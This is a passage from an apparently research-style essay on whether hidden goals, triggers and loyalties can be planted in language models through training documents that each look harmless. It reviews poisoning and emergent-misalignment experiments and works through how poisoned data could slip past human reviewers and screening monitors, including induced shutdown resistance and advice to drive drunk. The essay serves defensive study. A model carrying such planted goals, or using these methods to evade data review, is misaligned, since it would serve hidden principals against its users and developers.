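Banerjee also considers whether a loyalty could spread too far. In his example, someone tries to make a model favour Kim Jong Un on questions about Korea and instead gets one that supports authoritarian governments in general. He sees little evidence that this would stop an attacker, because planted loyalties in two earlier experiments worked as intended. The drift from Stalin to Lenin suggests that overgeneralising could be a bigger problem when the data refers to the principal only indirectly.

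A loyalty planted early also has to survive the rest of training. Banerjee argues that it would need to make the model resist attempts to change it, for instance by pretending to be loyal to its developers. A fondness for Marrow & Finch includes no such resistance, and ordinary fine-tuning removed more than half of the preference that Graf and colleagues planted in pretraining. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until they can direct an automated AI researcher to plant the loyalty, which would give them far more control than scattered web pages.

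One way to teach a model to put a merchant's profits ahead of a customer's needs is to train it on transcripts of an assistant doing so, but these would reveal the aim to any reviewer looking for disloyal assistants. A story about a butler who steers guests towards his employer's tea would attract less attention, and most models have already learned the persona of a devoted servant. But a model trained on the story might learn about butlers without changing its own behaviour, like the models that were trained on text about villains and still answered as before.

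## Conditional goals

A conditional goal has the form "when C, do G". For example, a model might steer the conversation to chess whenever the user has mentioned rain. Such a goal is harder to catch than one the model always pursues. The model must recognise the *condition*, which here means noticing that the user has mentioned rain. It must be capable of the *behaviour*, so it has to know enough about chess to bring it up. It also needs the *link*, a tendency to bring up chess when someone has mentioned rain and not otherwise.

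Any modern language model can already recognise talk of rain and discuss chess, so almost all it has to learn for this goal is to connect the two.

### Why separate documents don't supply the link

Suppose 20 percent of a model's conversations mention rain and 20 percent involve chess. These two figures leave the link completely open.

| How rain and chess overlap | Chess when rain comes up | Chess when it doesn't |
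|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 25% |
| By chance | 20% | 20% |
| Always | 100% | 0% |

In symbols, the link depends on

$$P(G \mid C) = \frac{P(C \text{ and } G)}{P(C)}.$$

Documents about rain are evidence about $P(C)$ and documents about chess are evidence about $P(G)$, but only documents in which both could have appeared are evidence about $P(C \text{ and } G)$. Ten thousand weather reports and ten thousand chess columns are just as probable if the target is "chess when it's sunny" as if it is "chess when it rains", so they add 0 bits, like the documents about barnacles in the case of the altered Darwin. Ann and Ben could recover their secret by comparing shares, but someone who read all the weather reports and chess columns together would still have no reason to think that rain should lead to chess.

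Models have trouble combining facts from separate documents even when the documents have something in common, as with Russ's marriage and his spouse's birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama 3 8B. They made the model store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, so that it could look them up in the right order, and they trained it to represent the connecting person internally. Neither remedy worked. They suspect that learning to produce a name as an answer doesn't teach a model to use that name to look up something else. Similarly, a model that can report that a user mentioned rain may be unable to use this fact to decide what to talk about.

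### What could supply it

One possible source of a conditional goal is a rule the model already knows. For example, the custom of saying "bless you" when someone sneezes appears often in language models' training data. If harmless documents gave a model old-fashioned manners, it might say "bless you" to a user who mentioned sneezing, even if none of those documents mentioned it. Balesni and colleagues' results offer some support. When one of two facts came from pretraining, Llama 3 8B combined them correctly about 20 percent of the time without writing out the steps. It could answer only about 65 percent of questions about the pretraining facts by themselves. But those questions tested facts, not conduct, and a model can use a known rule this way only if a suitable one exists. No familiar rule connects rain to chess. The closest is that people play indoor games in wet weather, which applies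 equally to cards.

A character whose conduct changes with circumstances could also supply the link. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of characters:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that character $i$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_i$ is how often the model plays that character. If training changes only the weights $w_i$, rewarding what a character does in one circumstance also makes the model more likely to do what that character does in others.

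The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, with two invented characters and one set of multiple-choice questions. Alice answers the questions when they are labeled A and declines them when they are labeled B, and Bob does the opposite. The model first learned to imitate both, playing each about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to A questions only, after which it played Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 percent on A questions and fell from 40 percent to zero on B questions, although the questions were the same and this round of training included none labeled B. The same pattern appeared in larger models and in a version with 20 characters and six labels.

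The second round of training taught the model half of a conditional rule, and the model got the other half from the character. But the first round had shown Alice declining B questions, so a reviewer could have found the whole rule there. Teaching a link through harmless documents alone would require a character the model had learned about in pretraining, perhaps a werewolf. A model that took on a werewolf's persona from stories set in daylight would presumably also act like one at the full moon. To link rain to chess, someone would have to invent a character, perhaps an innkeeper who brings out a chessboard on rainy afternoons. A single story about him would contain the condition, the behaviour and the link, and no reviewer would remove it. It would be harder to get the model to act like the innkeeper than to teach it about him.

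### Links from ordinary data

The third source is a correlation across the data, and the evidence for it comes from real training datasets. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that models show in the wrong context. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, told a user that 5 + 8 = 13 was wrong, then gave 13 as the correct answer. To find the causes of such mistakes, they used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers have published its training data.

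Tülu 3 sometimes wrote computer code in reply to formally worded questions that didn't call for any. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its fine-tuning data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one set of coding exercises. Another set of about 250 examples taught the model to correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues trained new models with fewer of these corrections, or added examples that accepted true claims, the models rejected fewer true claims.

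The assistant behaved correctly in these documents, and nobody had planned the result. A reviewer would have kept every document, because the link between formal wording and code was visible only in the proportions of the whole collection. This is the clearest evidence here that harmless documents can supply a link. However, each coding exercise contained both the formal wording and the code. A correlation can spread the evidence for a link over many documents, but the condition and the behaviour still appear together in individual documents. The documents will all look harmless only if the behaviour looks acceptable wherever it appears.

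Weak correlations are also slow to learn from. Suppose chess comes up in 3 percent of rainy conversations and 2 percent of dry ones. Starting from even odds, an ideal observer would typically need about 3,100 rainy conversations to reach odds of a thousand to one that the rates differ. A model that learned this pattern faithfully would bring up chess in only 3 percent of rainy conversations, too few to suggest a goal. The model might exaggerate the pattern, as the models trained on biased coins did. Unless it does, a strong tendency requires a strong correlation, and a reviewer who sorted the documents by topic could see that most of the rainy conversations turned to chess.

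### Poisonous recipes and fishing trips

A correlation can also confine bad behaviour to certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this because developers sometimes try to cure emergent misalignment by mixing good data with the harmful data. They generated 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with something poisonous in it, and 3,000 ordinary recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10, 20 or 30 percent of the recipes were poisonous.

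To test the models, the paper takes eight open-ended questions that researchers often use to detect emergent misalignment and creates a version of each that involves fish or the sea. These are the results it highlights for GPT-4o after training on the 20 percent mixture.

| Question | Misaligned answers, plain version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% |
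| Which historical figures to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% |
| What to do when bored | 0% | 8.7% |

The model also scored as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness, so it would have passed an ordinary evaluation. The rates of misaligned answers are low, and with 100 answers per question, the smallest may reflect only one or two. Misaligned answers were also less confined to the condition than the paper's main text suggests. The main text reports none on plain questions at any of the three proportions, but the appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave some on several plain questions even with 10 percent poisonous recipes.

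In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found a much larger effect by training models on a mixture of insecure computer code and ordinary helpful conversations. Without a system prompt, at most 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1 percent of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, even when the mixture was 90 percent insecure code. When a system prompt told the models to put their answers inside Python code, the rates were 22.3 and 31.2 percent, even though only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code. Training on good conversations afterwards reduced this conditional misalignment but did not quite remove it. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 0.41 percent of its answers with the coding prompt were still misaligned.

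None of the recipes included an instruction to misbehave at sea, so the models must have learned the condition from what the harmful examples had in common. But anyone who read a poisonous recipe would see the harm and remove it, and removing all of them would leave no harmful behavior for the models to associate with the sea. The experiment therefore shows how a model learns a condition, but not that someone could split the whole goal into harmless pieces.

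A third dataset comes closer to that. It contained the same kind of insecure code, but users had requested it for legitimate purposes, such as teaching a security class. GPT-4.1 trained on this data behaved well on plain questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 percent. A reviewer who judged each conversation in context might have kept them all, although a filter for insecure code would not have.

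### How clean data can create a condition

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training can reduce a model's errors in two ways, by changing how it behaves in general or by teaching it habits for particular contexts. A small calculation shows why good data favours the second. Suppose a fifth of the training conversations mention rain and turn to chess, and the rest mention neither. A model that ignores the weather can do no better than expect chess 20 percent of the time, and its average error is

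$$-0.2 \log_2 0.2 - 0.8 \log_2 0.8 \approx 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

per conversation. A model that has learned the link can bring this to zero. But if every training conversation mentioned rain and turned to chess, "always chess" would fit as well as "chess when it rains", and nothing in the data would favour the conditional rule. The dull conversations without rain or chess are contrast examples, and they do as much to teach the link as the rainy ones.

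In an extreme case, harmful data may have almost no effect until clean data is added. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B on poisoned examples alone, and then on poisoned examples mixed with clean, contrasting ones.

| Behaviour | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German when the prompt names the user as Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
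| Gives misaligned answers under one particular system prompt | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The model never answered in German when the prompt gave other names or none, and its misalignment under a normal system prompt stayed about the same as before training. Training for longer on the poisoned German examples alone produced no German either. The effect also appeared in a second small language model and in a simple image classifier, but Clarke and colleagues haven't tested pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models.

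Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always contained both the task and the condition, so the model could learn to link the behaviour to either one. It tended to link it to the task, which was more prominent. The clean examples contained the task without the behaviour, which made the condition the better predictor.

In the German experiment, the training examples were lists of numbers that a German-speaking copy of the same model had written, as in subliminal learning. A reader could see neither the behaviour nor the link, so less was visible than in the fish recipes. But, as usual with number lists, the teacher and student had to be the same model.

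These results suggest that a developer who buys data from several suppliers could miss a hidden condition by testing each batch separately. A batch could pass because it has no effect by itself, then create the condition when the developer adds good data from another source. The definition of a decomposition covers this case because it compares a model trained on all the ordinary data with one trained on the same data plus the fragments.

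Not every behaviour can be made to depend on every condition. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports making a model more favourable to Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but failing to make it more favourable to Reagan when a prompt mentioned Catholicism. If the link depended only on correlation, both directions should have been about equally easy.

### Where the condition stops

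Murray and colleagues point out that fine-tuning data demonstrates a behaviour but rarely specifies exactly when it should occur. Several rules usually fit the same examples, so the model may learn a broader or narrower one than anyone intended. The same problem arises in teaching a model allegiance to one tea merchant and not its rivals.

If the condition is a natural category, such as rain or fish, its boundary depends largely on concepts the model already has. In the recipe experiment, the harmful examples were all requests for fish or seafood dishes, and the good examples were all requests for other dishes. The conditions "seafood recipes", "anything about fish" and "anything to do with the sea" all fit this data. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a question about making money in the maritime industry, which mentions neither fish nor food, so it seems to have learned something like the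 broadest of the three. Similarly, models trained on the insecure code mixture were more misaligned when a question merely came with a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. Adding good examples from just outside the intended boundary, such as helpful conversations about harbours, would make the model more likely to learn a narrower rule.

Two examples are enough to locate a date cut-off if one falls just before it and the other just after, but the training data may not include such a pair. Barzdukas and colleagues created three characters with cut-offs of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each answered questions labelled with years up to its cut-off and declined later ones. In the examples that introduced them, the 2025 character was three times as common as the 2026 one. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 characters both answer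 such questions, so the reward couldn't distinguish them, yet the model played the 2025 character 81 percent of the time. This fits their proof that, in an idealised mixture, training increases the lead of whichever equally rewarded character was more common at the start.

Calendar dates also coincide with seasons and festivals. Suppose a model is meant to recommend Marrow & Finch only in December, and its examples show it doing so throughout December 2025 but not in October or November. The rules "in December", "after November 2025", "in winter" and "around Christmas" would all fit these examples reasonably well. Adding examples from the following January without the recommendation would rule out "after November 2025" and "in winter", but the model might still rely on mentions of Christmas, since many conversations don't include a date.

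A goal that depends on two ordinary circumstances must not apply when only one of them holds. For example, a model that should bring up chess when the user mentions rain and it is Sunday must not do so if only one of these is true.

| Training examples | Rules that fit |
|---|---|
| Rainy Sundays with chess, dry weekdays without | Rain; Sunday; either; both |
| The same, plus rainy weekdays without chess | Sunday; both |
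| The same, plus dry Sundays without chess | Both |

When a goal depends on $k$ circumstances instead of two, excluding every rule that requires only some of them takes $k$ kinds of near miss, each lacking a different circumstance. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on backdoors that used examples with only part of a trigger to exclude such rules. As with other contrast examples, a reviewer would have no reason to remove these near misses.

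Conjunctions are also much easier to learn than the parities that neural networks failed to learn. If the weather is unrelated to the day of the week, chess comes up in one in seven rainy conversations and in no dry ones, so each condition alone helps predict whether chess comes up. A narrower rule could still fit all the examples if, for instance, every rainy Sunday in the data fell in autumn.

A random string has no meaning that would help define its boundary. Eight characters chosen from 26 letters and ten digits carry about 41 bits, and the documents have to supply all of them unless a model can learn a string that no document shows. No familiar rule or persona would connect the string to chess either, so the model has to learn the link from correlation. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a model can learn such a link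 by accident. If it is trained with a fixed, arbitrary prompt, it may show what it learned only when that prompt is present.

Even when the trigger has fixed wording, the model can still learn a broader condition. If the trigger is one particular reference number, the training examples also fit the condition "any message with a reference number", unless some show other reference numbers without the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model also gave misaligned answers under prompts that told it to be honest, so the condition it learned was much broader than the wording it had seen. The name Michael was a more precise trigger in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, where the clean examples included other names.

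The kind of condition also affects who is more likely to find it. A tester who tried a few dozen everyday subjects might well include the sea, but one who guessed eight-character strings would face nearly three trillion possibilities. Someone screening the documents would spot the string more easily than an everyday subject, because a meaningless string that often appears beside talk of chess stands out in a simple count, while rain is mentioned in all kinds of documents.

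## Which objectives need a revealing document

Suppose someone wants a model to bring up chess whenever a message contains the reference number AX-4417-Q. The model knows about chess, but nothing it has learned would lead it to that number, and it is hard to see how a thousand harmless documents could hint at it. Some objectives may therefore be impossible to split across harmless-looking documents. If so, a reviewer who read every document would always have a chance of catching them.

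### The argument

The case for this has four steps.

1. A learner that considers a target improbable needs evidence before it will adopt it.
2. An innocuous fragment provides little evidence.
3. Arbitrary content, such as a reference number, belongs to no wider pattern that fragments could point to.
4. So some document has to state the target.

The argument that an objective needs a revealing document applies to reference numbers, invented merchants and detailed instructions, but not to general caution or Charles Darwin, because a model already has a concept of each and many documents can point to it. If the argument is right, that would be reassuring, because loyalty to one particular official is more dangerous than a vague respect for authority.

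### Counting the documents

The counting rule from re-identification also puts a price on a target. If the target starts $H$ bits short of even odds and each document adds at most $e$ bits in its favour, the number of documents $n$ needed to reach even odds is

$$n \ge \frac{H}{e}.$$

If the odds against a target start at a million to one, about 20 bits of evidence will make them even. A fragment that provides 0.1 bits is only 7 percent more probable if the target is true than if it is false, but 200 such fragments provide the 20 bits.

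More detailed targets are harder to teach. Suppose a model is meant to order tea once a year according to an exact plan, and every version of the plan is equally likely at the start.

| Detail | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the year | 365 | 8.5 |
| Number of tins | 100 | 6.6 |
| Merchant | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Delivery address | 1,000,000 | 19.9 |
| Heading for the invoice | 1,000 | 10.0 |
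| Whole plan | | about 65 |

At 0.1 bits per document, the plan needs 650 documents. At 0.01 bits it needs 6,500, which is still only 0.0016 percent of a collection of 400 million. The bound therefore sets a minimum number of fragments but doesn't make splitting impossible. Halving the information each fragment reveals doubles the number needed, and the target is unreachable only if the fragments reveal nothing.

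Alan Turing and I. J. Good invented a unit for this kind of evidence, the *deciban*, in 1940 while breaking German ciphers. One deciban, a third of a bit, multiplies the odds by about 5/4, and ten multiply them by ten. Good thought that one deciban was about the smallest change in belief that people could reasonably put a number on. If a human reviewer can't notice anything smaller, about 60 fragments could move an ideal learner from million-to-one odds against a target to even odds without the reviewer noticing any of them.

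Language models add up evidence in their prompts. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures this in decibans, relative to each model's starting belief. Every model in the study assigned a higher probability to the correct verdict on a hypothesis after 16 pieces of evidence than after none.

The bound also requires the limit $e$ to cover what a document adds for a learner that has already seen the others, but a reviewer who reads the document alone judges only what it adds by itself. In the XOR scheme, Ann's share reveals nothing alone but reveals the secret to anyone who holds Ben's. Judged one at a time, the shares have an $e$ of zero, so the formula would give an infinite number of documents when an ideal observer needs two. Training is poor at combining shares like these, so the bound is still a reasonable guide for evidence that builds up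 gradually.

### What it takes to convince a real model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how hard it is to teach a model a claim to which it assigns a low probability. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on news articles, textbook pages and other documents that a language model had written as if a false fact were true. They tried 24 false facts, one at a time, some plausible, such as an invented decision by a golfer, and others absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Each false fact appeared openly in the documents.

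The model typically came to believe a fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and absurd facts took more documents than plausible ones. If the model had started at odds of a million to one against a fact, each document would have provided 0.002 to 0.01 bits of evidence. An ideal reader would get far more from a textbook page that states the fact outright.

These results support the claim that improbable targets need evidence. The probability the original model gave the false version of a fact predicted how well the training would work, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. It was a better predictor than the model's own rating of the fact's plausibility. Even when a model learned an absurd fact, its belief could be inconsistent. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

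Slocum and colleagues also found that models learn a fact less well from documents that hint at it than from documents that state it plainly. Revising vague documents to support the fact more directly and consistently helped substantially, while making them more realistic helped much less.

In other ways, the model behaved unlike an ideal observer. A second copy of a document contains no new evidence, but for the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as using a larger set when the researchers kept the amount of training fixed. For one absurd fact, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of belief from 80 to 50 percent. Whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none also made no difference. The value of $e$ therefore depends on how a model is trained as well as on what a document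 says.

The reason a target is improbable may matter too. An inverse cube law is improbable because much of a model's training data contradicts it, while the reference number AX-4417-Q is improbable only because so many other reference numbers are possible. This may be partly why 250 documents were enough to teach a meaningless trigger, although that experiment also differed in other ways, including the stage of training.

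### Readers who see less than the learner

The bound depends on how much the learner can learn from a document, but the argument's second step depends on how much a reviewer can learn from it. These can differ greatly. For example, lists of numbers increased a model's preference for wolves, and the filters in *Knowingly Wrong* let through nearly all of the false facts that made models misbehave.

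Ordinary language can have this effect too. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open-weight models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected a single belief about oneself, such as being incapable or unlovable, but at most 1.2 percent of the replies contained words naming the belief.

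The researchers then gave the models everyday situations with six possible replies, one for each belief. On kinds of question not covered in training, the models chose the reply matching the trained belief 31 to 41 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent before training. Training the models on neutral replies to the same events did not produce this increase. The trained belief also changed the models' behavior on other tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable were about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they could answer.

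Wu and colleagues also rated how easy it was to infer the belief from each training sentence, and trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on the easier or the harder half. Training on all the sentences had moved this model by 22 points. The harder half moved it 4.3 points less than the easier half, but the effect spread to the untrained questions in about the same proportion. So the effect didn't depend on the few sentences that almost gave the belief away.

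A reviewer looking for gloomy remarks could still have removed many of these reactions. The belief was also not new to the models, and they didn't always learn the intended one. After training on reactions from someone who feels unlovable, they shifted more towards "worthless" than "unlovable". Clinicians also confused these two beliefs most often.

### Recipes and drunk driving

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* reports the largest test of whether readers can predict what a model will learn. Its collection contains 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 questions and answers. Each dataset makes a small model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, including acting like someone from the nineteenth century, resisting shutdown and encouraging drunk driving.

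One of the drunk-driving datasets opens with questions about leftover chicken, taco seasoning and why people carry the one when adding. The answers are breezy and reassuring. A tired cook, for example, is told that there is no need to brown the sausages first. After training on this dataset, a model told someone who had drunk two glasses of wine that they could definitely drive home. The model may have learned to tell people that whatever they had in mind was fine. If so, a reviewer had no reason to object to any of the answers, because reassurance was appropriate for the questions in the dataset.

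The researchers then trained five other models on every dataset, using Llama and Qwen models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. In 72 percent of cases, the dataset made the behaviour more common in all five. Most of the effects therefore came from something in the data that different models could learn, unlike the preferences hidden in number lists. Datasets whose effects were hardest to predict were less likely to affect all five models. Of the datasets whose effects all three language-model auditors failed to predict, 53 percent affected all five, compared with 84 percent of those that all three got right.

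The team also asked 21 machine learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would induce. They could read every row, so they had more evidence than a reviewer who reads one document at a time. Many datasets induced several behaviours, and the main score counted any of them as correct.

| Who predicted | Named any induced behaviour | Named the intended behaviour |
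|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| Frontier language model | 86% | 57% |

The frontier model's lead shows that whether a dataset looks innocuous depends a lot on the reviewer, and one that looks innocuous to an expert may not to a language model. But the 86 percent somewhat overstates the model's ability. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the dataset would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67 percent of the datasets in the test. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

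These datasets are weaker evidence for splitting than their number suggests. The team found them with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters, and the effects were often small. In one nineteenth-century example, only 6 of 81 answers showed any sign of the persona, and one of those placed the speaker in the 1950s. Training on ordinary data also made some of the behaviours more common. In response, the researchers extended the collection to 18 behaviours and adopted a stricter rule that compares each dataset with random samples of ordinary data.

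Only 66 percent of 540 datasets from the extended collection passed the stricter rule again for their intended behaviour when models were retrained on them. Of those, 96 percent also induced at least one other behaviour, and the average was four. Someone who wanted a model to encourage drunk driving and otherwise behave normally would rarely get that from such data.

The experiment did not include the subset test that a decomposition requires, so a dozen of the 150 rows might have produced most of the effect. Language models can also already perform all eight behaviours, so the datasets only had to make a familiar behaviour more likely and did not have to convey a name, a number or a plan. The datasets therefore show that a reviewer can underestimate a document, but not that arbitrary content can be split.

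In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, an Anthropic study, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) also found that training data can pass a screening monitor and still make a model misaligned.

### Numbers and random sequences

Arbitrary content can still have a wider pattern. The number 883 is no easier to guess than 882, but GPT-3.5 learned the function $x + 883$ from example inputs and outputs that all followed that rule.

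Any one of those examples gives the number away, however. Someone who sees that 100 becomes 983 can find it by subtraction. To spread the evidence more thinly, each output would have to contain an error, like the distances in the Locations task. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. A single pair then locates the number only to within about 200 either way. Averaging $n$ pairs divides the error by $\sqrt{n}$, so the number of pairs needed for 95 percent confidence that the estimate is within $w$ of the true number is

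$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 100}{w}\right)^2.$$

A sample of 385 pairs is enough to estimate the right number to within 10. Finding the exact number means getting within half a unit, which takes about 154,000 pairs. A disposition that only has to be roughly right may therefore take far fewer pairs to split into fragments than one that has to be exact.

This method works only if the model can already apply the kind of rule involved. GPT-3.5 could already add, so the examples only had to supply one number. A random string of words doesn't follow from a familiar rule, so it is a better test of the claim that arbitrary content can't be split across fragments.

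Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) carried out such a test in *Winter Soldier* to give dataset owners a way to find out whether someone had trained a model on their data. Each secret was a prompt of 256 random tokens and a response of one to ten random tokens. The researchers kept the secrets out of the training data and planted other texts instead, which made up less than 0.005 percent of the tokens. They then pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

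The models measurably learned the secrets. For each token of the response, the test checked whether it was among the model's 20 most likely continuations, out of 49,136 possible tokens. A model that had not trained on the planted texts would pass about once in 2,500 attempts. With four secrets and five-token responses, the probability of matching the largest model's result by chance was about $10^{-55}$.

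That figure shows that the planted texts almost certainly had an effect, but not that the model could recite the secret. Identifying one token among 49,136 takes 15.6 bits, and narrowing the choice to 20 takes 11.3, so a token that passes the test can be up to 4.3 bits short of certain. The researchers do show an example in which the secret prompt produced the secret response and other prompts did not.

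Bouaziz and colleagues also tried a method closer to cutting the secret into pieces, in which each document paired one token from the prompt with one from the response and filled the rest with random tokens. This worked much less well. With a 360-million-parameter model and one-token responses, the probability of getting the result by chance was about $10^{-4}$ at best, compared with $10^{-14}$ for the main method. Planting the complete secret worked best.

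The main method succeeded because the planted texts changed the model's weights in roughly the way that training on the secret would have. The third step of the argument is therefore false as stated, because texts can convey arbitrary content through their effect on the weights even if that content fits no pattern a reader could recognise.

The planted texts were innocuous in two of the three senses, since they were harmless and told a reader nothing about the secret, but they were not ordinary. They looked like gibberish, and a standard text-quality classifier marked every one as low quality. The researchers also assumed that they knew the model's design and tokenizer, though texts prepared with a model of one size did work on models of other sizes. Nobody has shown that ordinary prose can teach a random sequence in this way.

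### Stating something without revealing it

According to the argument, some document must *state* the target, but it can do so without revealing the aim. A parts catalogue that lists AX-4417-Q gives the model the full part number, and a reviewer has no reason to remove the catalogue. Some document probably has to name Marrow & Finch before a model can favour the merchant, but the name could appear in a story about a wet afternoon. In both cases the reviewer can see the arbitrary content but doesn't know that anyone cares about it.

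Exact details still take many documents to teach, because each one needs documents that bear on it. If the plan is to order eleven tins of tea, no number of stories about the merchant or the delivery address will favour eleven over twelve. Some documents have to favour eleven, and a reviewer may become suspicious when so many characters own eleven of something. The 650 documents in the earlier calculation would need to cover all five details, with each document contributing 0.1 bits.

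The training documents also have to link the details to something the assistant does. Separate documents about the merchant, the date and the number of tins don't teach a model to place an order. A document that shows the link will contain at least two parts of the plan, and whether it reveals the aim depends on how the behaviour looks in that document. Buying tea for someone who asked for it looks helpful, but secretly spending a customer's money for the merchant's benefit looks disloyal, whoever the merchant is.

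This suggests a better test than whether the content is arbitrary. A target needs a revealing document if some essential part of it looks objectionable wherever it appears and the model won't fill in that part on its own. A reference number doesn't look objectionable, so it doesn't need one. Cheating a customer does look objectionable, but a model might fill in the cheating from a persona it has already learned, such as a servant who will do anything for his master. Experiments have not shown whether harmless documents could make an assistant adopt such a persona and act on it against its users.

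The evidence that models can learn specific targets, such as responses to trigger phrases, does not show that those targets can be taught when split across documents. *Gaperon* (2025) deliberately planted harmless triggers, each followed by text in another language, in the pretraining data for its English and French models. All three models learned to switch languages, and the larger ones did so more reliably. But every planted document contained both the trigger and the response.

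Souly and colleagues also tested switching from English to German in one of their experiments, partly because English text seldom continues in German without training, which made the effect of the poison easy to measure. Pretraining data already contains harmful replies to harmful requests, however, so a model that produces one at that stage may have learned nothing from the poison.

The table below lists targets roughly in order, from those a model already knows to those it would have to learn from scratch. "Splitting" here means teaching a target through documents that each look harmless.

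| Target | What the learner already knows | What it must be taught | Evidence of splitting | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous persona, such as Darwin | The character and his opinions | That the assistant is him | Yes, with facts in the prompt | Right identity in 80–100% of attempts for the most famous figures |
| A common belief about oneself | The belief and how it affects people | That it applies to the assistant | Partial: many reactions hint at the belief | Usually the right belief, sometimes a similar one |
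| A general behaviour, such as acting distressed | The behaviour | To show it more often | Yes, in small models | Often low rates, usually with other behaviours |
| A liking for a well-known subject | The subject and its associations | The liking | Yes | Can drift, as from Stalin to Lenin |
| An everyday link, such as rain and chess | Both halves | The link | Partial: harmless documents that each contain both halves | Often broader or narrower than intended |
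| A change of language after a trigger | The languages | The trigger and the link | None: each document contained the whole lesson | More reliable in larger models |
| A hidden number, such as 883 | How to add | The number | None: a single example gives it away | Exact in some cases |
| A random sequence | The separate tokens | Their order | Yes, but the texts were gibberish | Among the 20 likeliest tokens |
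| A famous figure with one trait changed | The original figure | The changed trait | None | Unknown |
| Loyalty to an unknown merchant | How loyal servants behave | Who the merchant is, and that the assistant serves it | None | Unknown |
| An exact plan for an unknown principal | The ordinary actions involved | The principal, every detail and the link between them | None | Unknown |
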